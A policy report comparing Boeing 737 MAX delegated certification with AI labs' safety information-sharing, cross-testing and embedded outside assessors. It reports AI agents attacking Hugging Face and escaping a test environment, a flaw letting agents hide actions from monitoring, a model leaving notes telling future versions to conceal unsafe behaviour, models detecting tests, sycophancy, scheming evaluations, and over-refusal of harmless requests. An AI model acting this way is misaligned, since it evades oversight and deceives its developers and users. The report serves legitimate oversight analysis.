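Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The fullest account of how the aircraft was approved is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

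The investigation found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew of a possible danger and did not tell the FAA. According to a passage quoted by AirInsight, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but they never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes. Separately, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, as Business Jet Traveler notes. Boeing did not report the result and was not legally required to do so.

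In these cases, delegation meant that people who understood the aircraft were checking it, and they noticed problems that outside inspectors might never have noticed. But they worked for a company with a schedule to meet, and their warnings did not reach anyone outside it.

The committee also obtained Boeing's internal survey of its representatives from 2016, the year before the FAA approved the aircraft. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these figures before either crash. The survey measured perceptions, not how many approvals the pressure changed, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Even so, other statistics are unlikely to count reviewers who are afraid to report pressure.

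Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, told the committee that in June 2018 he had asked the head of the 737 programme to halt production for a time because exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson was not an authorized representative, and the committee did not trace either crash to faults in the factory, but his account still shows what response a Boeing employee could expect when asking for a delay.

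AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the committee's account, arguing that Boeing was hardly under financial pressure because its annual profit rose from about $3.3 billion when it launched the aircraft to more than $5 billion by the first flight. This is a fair point about the company's solvency, but it does little to rebut the survey, because a profitable company can still press its engineers to meet a deadline.

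Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence. Three years later, a panel of outside experts reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

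### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but tried to protect the people who carry it out:

- Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative whom a company selects.
- Supervisors at makers of large airliners may not interfere with a representative's work, and the FAA can seek fines if they do.
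- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of critical design features.

The Act also created the expert panel that reported in 2024, and it extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

The rule against interference has not ended the problem. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had judged that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The representative's refusal suggests that some of the protection works, but the fact that this happened about three years after the law passed suggests that a ban alone does not remove the motive to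 interfere.

Boeing has nevertheless kept its delegated authority. The FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a power the agency had withdrawn after the crashes. Boeing would issue them in alternate weeks and FAA inspectors in the others, so the agency could compare its inspectors' work directly with Boeing's.

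### Why the FAA still delegates

The FAA defends delegation by saying it could not do all the certification work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes using company employees for certification as "nearly universal in manufacturing". After the House investigation, the FAA maintained that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

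Elwell's estimate came from an agency defending its own practice, but money is only part of the difficulty. An FAA engineer who goes ten years without designing a flight control system will gradually lose the ability to judge a new one. AI labs could make this argument more strongly, since their methods change much faster.

The argument is a reason to use company experts, but not to let the company control their pay or to delegate everything to them. The FAA can leave routine calculations to Boeing and examine for itself the few features that could cause a crash, which is roughly what Congress told it to do.

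A Boeing representative judges their own employer's product every day. A secondee to an AI review body could stay out of cases involving their employer, but that employer would still decide their next job. If a Google researcher on loan found an OpenAI model safe just as Google was about to launch a competing one, the researcher could guess, without being told, that Google would have preferred a different finding.

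Secondees therefore need protection from their own employer during the loan and afterwards, for as long as the employer can reward or punish them for the review. The FAA can fine a manufacturer that interferes, but a private body like the Standards Authority could rely only on the lab's secondment contract and on its members' willingness to enforce that contract against one another.

### Anonymity among three companies

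Pooled data would avoid these questions of loyalty if the contributors stayed anonymous, but ASIAS suggests that a few AI labs pooling data would mostly recognise one another.

When an airline reads about another airline's incident, it could have happened at any of about 40 companies. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only contributors, each would have only two companies to consider. Averages would also reveal too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three labs averaged six serious security incidents last quarter. A lab that had two incidents could work out that the others had 16 between them. If one of those labs then admitted to three, the last must have had 13. An airline doing the same subtraction would learn only the combined total for the other 40.

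In 2016, ASIAS included 45 airlines but only two manufacturers, according to NHTSA (2016), the federal road-safety agency. If a finding was about an unnamed manufacturer, each of the two would have known whether it was about the other. Frontier labs are in the same position because there are also few of them.

Adding members would only partly hide which lab an incident came from. If the six signatories of the White House accord were members, each lab would have five possible sources for any incident at another lab, but the details would often rule some out. Airline data is harder to trace because many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, whose recorders log the same measurements. An AI incident might involve a product feature that only one company sells, or happen in the week of a well-known launch. An editor could remove such details, but a warning that didn't say which agent escaped,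 from which test environment, or how would not help another lab fix its own environment.

Anonymity works better for common, minor events. If every lab sees thousands of attempts a month to trick its models into ignoring their safeguards, a neutral holder of the data could group the attempts by method and publish industry totals. It could wait to publish a warning about a method until every contributing lab had seen it, so that the warning wouldn't identify any one lab. Rare and serious incidents, which other labs could learn the most from, would still be the easiest to trace to a particular lab.

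For those, the labs could borrow other parts of ASIAS by giving the data to an organization with no product to sell, having a board approve each query, and banning punitive use. INPO's confidential reviews already rely more on such restrictions than on hiding the plant's identity from its reviewers. A lab would have to accept that its rivals could often guess where a report came from, and rely on their agreement not to use the guess in certain ways.

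## What AI labs already exchange: the Frontier Model Forum and cross-testing

Six AI companies already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Neither arrangement seems to have required a lab to send researchers to a rival or explain how it trains its models, which is probably one reason both went ahead.

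### Who does the Forum's work

The Forum tries to identify good safety practices, supports research and helps its members exchange information. It does not inspect or grade their models. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, and it does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*.

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted its oil-safety institute to be separate from lobbying in the same way. But four of the six board members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles at the companies they represent. These four can keep the Forum out of politics while handling political questions for their employers. By contrast, the utility chief executives on INPO's board can order changes at their own plants.

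The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The annual report gives no staff count, but if each employee cost $250,000 a year, the Forum could employ at most 12 people, even if it spent all its 2025 revenue on staff.

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's expertise comes from its members' employees. The duties in its job advertisement for an *AI Safety Manager* include organising workshops with experts from member companies and managing the drafting of guidelines. In a similar advertisement, the Forum seeks a *Head of AI Security* to coordinate experts from inside and outside the membership. The terms on its *Membership* page require companies to take part in such events and fund the Forum for at least three years. None of these documents mentions secondment, so the experts appear to do this work alongside their usual jobs.

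A workshop takes up a few days of a lab researcher's time, while a secondment might take a year. The Forum also learns less from a workshop, because experts can choose what to mention and then go back to their labs. The AI Safety Manager is supposed to build consensus among the members, a method that helped weaken API's drilling standards.

Still, part-time experts can produce useful tools. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a system for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Under this system, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much extra hacking ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A company can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. Companies can agree on such a scale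 without revealing their training methods. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it invited comments until 21 December 2026.

The members have also paid outsiders to do research, as did many of the rivals in Majewski's sample of joint ventures. The Forum manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme backed by its four founding companies and several philanthropists. One grant recipient wrote a 322-question test of how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research.

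### What the 2025 agreement covers

In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members had started cautiously, with material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure the relevant researchers at other companies knew about them.

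The agreement covers three kinds of information. The examples in the table come from the Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, and the last column is an inference.

| What members may share | Examples | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data, inputs designed to make a model misbehave | Where the sharer's safeguards are weak |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | A little about the sharer's security |
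| Capabilities of concern | Skill at hacking, at developing biological or chemical weapons, or at acting without human control | What an unreleased model can do, if the sharer reports it before launch |

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The list also includes "safety-specific" model development, so a lab that receives a collection of jailbreaks could generate similar examples and train its own model to resist them.

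Rules about how shared information may be used are harder to enforce than rules about disclosing it. If a lab reports that its next model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a rival's safety team may use the warning to prepare tests. But the team could also mention it to colleagues who decide what the rival builds next, and the first lab would struggle to prove that those colleagues had acted on it.

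The three categories do not cover model weights, prices, launch dates or a general account of how a member trains its models. Embarrassing safety failures are less clear-cut. A model's escape from a test environment would seem to fit under vulnerabilities or model autonomy, but sharing is voluntary, so the developer could choose not to share it.

The full agreement is not public. A comment on the discussion site GreaterWrong, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter also sees an advantage in private channels, because a lab's lawyers and press officers might let rivals see sensitive safety research that they would not want made public.

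In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe these improvements in detail, and it has not published how many items members shared or how many members contributed, so one company could have supplied nearly everything.

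Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak would help criminals. But the Forum could release an annual total for each category without revealing a technique or a company's name. ASIAS is also confidential, yet its auditors were able to publish a count of the safety measures that had come from its data.

In its May brief, the Forum also defends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to government, arguing that companies will share less if telling the Forum about a problem creates a duty to tell a regulator. The case of the airlines that left their self-reporting scheme over fears of punishment supports this argument, though the Forum's members would be among the companies required to report. The separation would help most with near misses and early warning signs, which the Forum wants companies to share even when they are too minor for a formal report.

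### Cooperation against copying

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also using the Forum to catch Chinese developers copying their models. The story relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

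The copying technique is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them, which usually costs much less than building one from scratch. Labs often distil their own models to make smaller versions. They object to adversarial distillation, their term for someone else distilling their models against their terms of service.

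Suppose someone trying to copy AI models wants nine million answers and buys three million from each of three labs, using 1,000 accounts at each. Every account collects 3,000 answers and looks like an ordinary business customer. If the labs compare payment details or the wording of the questions, they may discover that one buyer controls all 3,000 accounts. The press reports do not specify which details the labs actually exchange.

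Labs can share this information easily because an outsider has caused the harm. A warning about suspicious accounts describes the copier and reveals very little about how the lab built its model. It also protects the lab's own property. If the copier trains a cheap competitor on Google's answers, OpenAI may lose customers too, so it benefits from helping Google stop the copying. According to one anonymous person familiar with their findings, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit.

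In the earlier loan example, the lender lost more than it gained. Suppose instead that a lab spends $20,000 preparing a list of suspicious accounts, and that getting the copier blocked elsewhere saves it $1 million in sales. The lab would send the list even if its rivals sent nothing back, so this exchange is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Reporting a safety failure has almost the opposite effect. A lab that tells its rivals that its model deceived testers admits a fault in its product to companies competing for its customers. It also takes on the legal and trade-secret risks described earlier.

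Jailbreaks fall somewhere between copying and safety failures. Sharing one reveals a weakness in the sharer's model, but the same trick may work on other companies' models, and all the labs want to stop the people using it. Unsurprisingly, collections of jailbreaks are among the few things the Forum has confirmed its members share.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, argues that stopping distillation is safety work. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), his June statement to a House subcommittee, he explained that a model copied this way can gain the original's hacking skills without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it. This danger is real, but the labs would want to stop the copying even if every copy were safe. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information if sharing it cost them sales.

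Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. The labs worry about the law even where their commercial interests align.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

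Each company used the other's public application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's machines. The companies also relaxed some of the filters outside the models that would have blocked dangerous test questions, so the results describe the models more than the products people use, which have extra protections.

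*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. In the most laborious test, a version of Claude played a user in thousands of conversations with the models, inventing difficult situations such as a financial adviser who wanted help cheating a client. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, and researchers reviewed some of them by hand. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,250 conversations, the longest of which ran to 80 turns.

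Anthropic found no model from either company severely misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models in most tests, though it refused harmless requests slightly more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Anthropic's opening summary groups o4-mini with o3 among the good performers, but in the detailed results it was closer to the weaker models on misuse.

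OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they avoided many errors but were less useful. In tests for scheming, which covers deceptive behaviour, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

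Each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, and Anthropic used its own model as the judge. But the judge was usually not told which model it was scoring, and both companies published some results favorable to the other. They also exchanged findings before publication to catch misunderstandings, much as INPO lets a utility correct errors before a report is final. If two companies tested each other every year, they could use this exchange to soften each other's criticism.

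The companies learned something from the exercise, though perhaps not much. Anthropic's results largely confirmed problems that OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI found the less familiar tests valuable, including one that checked whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. A rival's tests are worth having because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, there are far more possible test scenarios than any one research team can explore.

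### What the companies kept to themselves

Neither company had to hand over model weights, source code, training data or release plans. The researchers stayed with their employers and worked with models that any customer could already use. The arrangement therefore avoided most of the burdens and risks of a secondment.

OpenAI had slightly more access than Anthropic. It could read and quote the reasoning Claude wrote out before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning.

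An API also carries information in both directions. The developer receives the tester's questions and could store them to train its next model to pass the tests. The tester receives the model's answers and, with enough of them, could train its own model to imitate a rival's, which is called distillation. The two companies already distrusted each other over this kind of access. In August 2025, the month they published the results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

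### What testing through an interface cannot establish

A tester who sees only a model's answers can discover that some are deceptive, but will have difficulty finding out why. If the answers include false claims that the model checked its work, the tester can count those claims and see which questions produce them. To learn whether training had rewarded answers for sounding finished, the tester would need the developer's training records. Without those records, the tester would also find it hard to know whether a later fix removed the cause or only made the false claims harder to detect.

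A good result is also hard to interpret. If a tester holds 1,250 independent conversations and never sees the model take a particular dangerous action, the tester can be 95% confident only that it happens in fewer than about one in 400 conversations of that kind. A popular model may have millions of conversations a day. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because ordinary users are much less provocative than testers, but the test does not measure that rate.

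Models may also detect that they are being tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sonnet 4 suspected that its instructions were role-play or a trick. A model that suspects this might behave better than it would in normal use, and its answers alone might not show it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against exact comparisons, since each knew its own models and tools much better than the other's. Anthropic could not test o3-pro because its software did not work well with that model's API. Claude scored below o3 in one jailbreak test but matched it once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. A researcher on loan from the other company might have spotted such problems sooner.

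The exercise also left out everything that happens inside a lab before a release. It could not have detected weak security or a badly designed test environment like the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later. A lab could offer API access to a model before launch, but that would reveal when it planned to launch. The outside assessors OpenAI has since engaged can see much more, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

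### An attempt at a second agreement

In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, each would get API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the other's data. Testing through an API exposes the tester's questions to the developer and the model's answers to the tester. The ban on keeping data could address both leaks if it covered the questions as well as the answers.

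The outlets disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. Mint reported that they were, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, dates the near-deal to before the summer's security incidents. This timing fits better with Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, which claims that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. But Ehsan was writing for an investment site, and neither company had confirmed the collapse.

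A binding contract would have made the one-off experiment an obligation that was harder for either lab to drop when relations worsened. But under the reported terms, it would have covered only models already on sale.

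## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab, with access to internal models, documents or staff. Unlike with secondment, the lab keeps its researchers, its files can stay on its own machines, and no rival's employee needs to see them. The assessor can also examine unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do when they tested each other's models through an interface.

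Both companies promised this kind of access in September 2026. OpenAI's first agreements, two months later, gave assessors more access than they had ever had at the company but much less than it had promised.

### The September pledges

CNBC (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the first to pledge continuing, employee-level access for independent assessors, around the time of an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also give assessors "employee-like access". Amodei also wants a waiver from competition law so that labs can coordinate, but a lab can admit an assessor without any agreement with a competitor.

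In mid-September, Anthropic announced that it would embed employees of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work, though it wrote that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing a trial of some "elements" of embedding with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

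The Accenture team was to have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A damning report from the assessors would make those tools harder to promote, and neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

Anthropic already had a small precedent for giving outsiders employee-level access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, as an outside researcher who had recently received it from Anthropic. Giving such access to one trusted researcher is much easier than giving it to a permanent team whose members change.

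### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI had let assessors in twice before Altman's promise. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR said it took no payment.

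The three investigators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. OpenAI controlled both the time allowed and the number of investigators, and increasing either would have reduced this problem.

OpenAI could also redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the discussion site LessWrong, still objected to calling it independent, because OpenAI could refuse future access to investigators whose findings it disliked. The statement about redactions addresses what was removed from this report, but it does not establish whether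 concern about future access made anyone more cautious.

For the other visit, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and their OpenAI-issued devices "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

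The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Testing through an interface would probably have missed it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

The publication terms were stricter than for the Hugging Face report. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not judge how much the redactions mattered.

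### Three dismissals in October

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside assessors. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside assessors who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

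Both accounts could describe the same conduct. An employee dismissed for showing an assessor a document without permission would have broken a rule on sensitive information and also lost the job over contact with an assessor. No public evidence shows what the three disclosed or whether OpenAI had authorised it.

The dismissals could harm later assessments even if OpenAI was within its rights. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. INPO depends on plant workers speaking frankly to its evaluators. An embedded assessor also needs frank answers, and employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably give short ones.

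### What the four assessors may see

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, the non-profit Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines what happens inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the subject of each organisation's assessment and the protocols for on-site security, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

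The blogger thezvi quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other main accounts are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Subject | Models and data | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
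| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without a list | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |
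| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | None described | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, their written-out reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Its own report, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

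Apollo planned to send six people for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with the 18 that METR's team had for Hugging Face. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To help Apollo look for causes, OpenAI agreed to show it the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the rewards and any available reasoning, and to let it question the model at intermediate checkpoints.

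Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can check the monitoring records and publish the gap if it appears there. If it doesn't, Apollo must ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

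The rule stops an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact and stops OpenAI from suppressing a claim without leaving some trace. It works less well for the engineer, because in a small team a request to confirm that a particular monitor was off may reveal who mentioned it.

Transluce's agreement has the clearest route for complaints. If OpenAI refuses access or demands a redaction that Transluce thinks is unreasonable, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

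But Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can test released models, at least through an interface, but they can test internal-only models only if they are embedded at the company. The public will therefore learn nothing from the part of the assessment that requires embedding.

### How far this falls short of employee access

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Several critics compared the programme with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

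Pre-approval at least assures employees on the list that the company permits the conversation, an advantage that the October dismissals make easier to see. But OpenAI decides who can tell an assessor that a test is weak or that a team ignored a warning, and the assessor may not know enough about the company to suggest the right person.

Von Arx also objected that no assessor can use OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. A safety document records what a team decided, but the messages may show that some engineers disagreed and why. OpenAI has a reasonable ground for refusing full access, because its Slack probably also contains launch dates, legal advice and private matters unrelated to safety. But it could give an assessor access to only the channels about one training run, which the published terms do not offer.

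OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic had written much the same in September, but there were none when Altman made the promise on 12 September either. Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

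OpenAI also has less room to choose flattering material for METR than for Transluce. METR's assessment covers the largest reinforcement learning run to date, which is an objective choice, and METR sets its own priorities within the run. Transluce sees "select" tests chosen by OpenAI. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in which assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is less expansive than the proposal.

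As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had promised to hold back a model until it passed certain tests, none of the assessors would be responsible for checking whether it kept that promise.

Apollo's pilot may have become narrower still. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo could hardly determine whether models had tried to subvert controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, which was one of its four original questions. EconoTimes is a weak source for a serious charge, and Apollo's own reports should settle it.

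### Why secrets still get in the way

Embedding outside assessors in a company avoids involving its rivals, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo still lets OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property, or for security or technical reasons. OpenAI may not withhold information merely because a finding would be unfavourable.

According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that labs worry assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Assessors can remember how a training run went even if they cannot take a laptop home. The pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one organisation was assessing four competitors at the same time. Greenblatt had access inside Anthropic and later spent six days at OpenAI. Neither account suggests that he carried anything from one to the other, but either company could conceivably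 claim that he did.

The risk to intellectual property is still smaller than with a secondee, who returns to building models, because an assessor who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic goes there to review them. The risk grows if the assessor later takes a job at a lab. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which in other professions usually delay a move to an employer with an interest in what the person has learned. California's rule against non-compete clauses could make a long cooling-off period hard to enforce.

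Assessors also have secrets to protect. OpenAI will supply the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's pilot, and Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models. Unless the agreement prevents it, OpenAI could record those tests and train on them. Tests that run through an interface can be given some technical protection. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a privately administered benchmark from the organisation MLCommons. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that, with this benchmark, Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An assessor reading training records on a lab's computer has much less privacy.

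### The access that "Frontier AI Auditing" proposed

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework, "Frontier AI Auditing", had 47 co-authors and argued that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information the lab does not publish, according to MINT Research.

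Under the framework, auditors should verify a lab's claims about safety and security, and judge both its systems and its practices against relevant standards. OpenAI's pilots focus on the systems. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests comes closest to an audit of practices, but it covers only one type of test at one stage of development.

"Frontier AI Auditing" also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest covers time-limited audits of a system. The highest is continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

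OpenAI's pilots are towards the bottom of this scale because they last weeks or months and examine agreed subjects. More time alone would not take them to the top, because a company with something to hide would leave it out of the selected documents and keep the people who knew about it off the approved list. To catch such a company, an auditor has to be able to choose some documents and employees without its approval. Even if OpenAI has nothing to hide, an assessment on these terms could not prove it.

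Even a friendly lab might hesitate to let an auditor choose files freely, since the auditor would eventually open one that explains how the lab trains its best model. Stronger assurance partly conflicts with tighter secrecy, and the lab alone now decides where to compromise.

### Who pays the assessors, and what else they depend on

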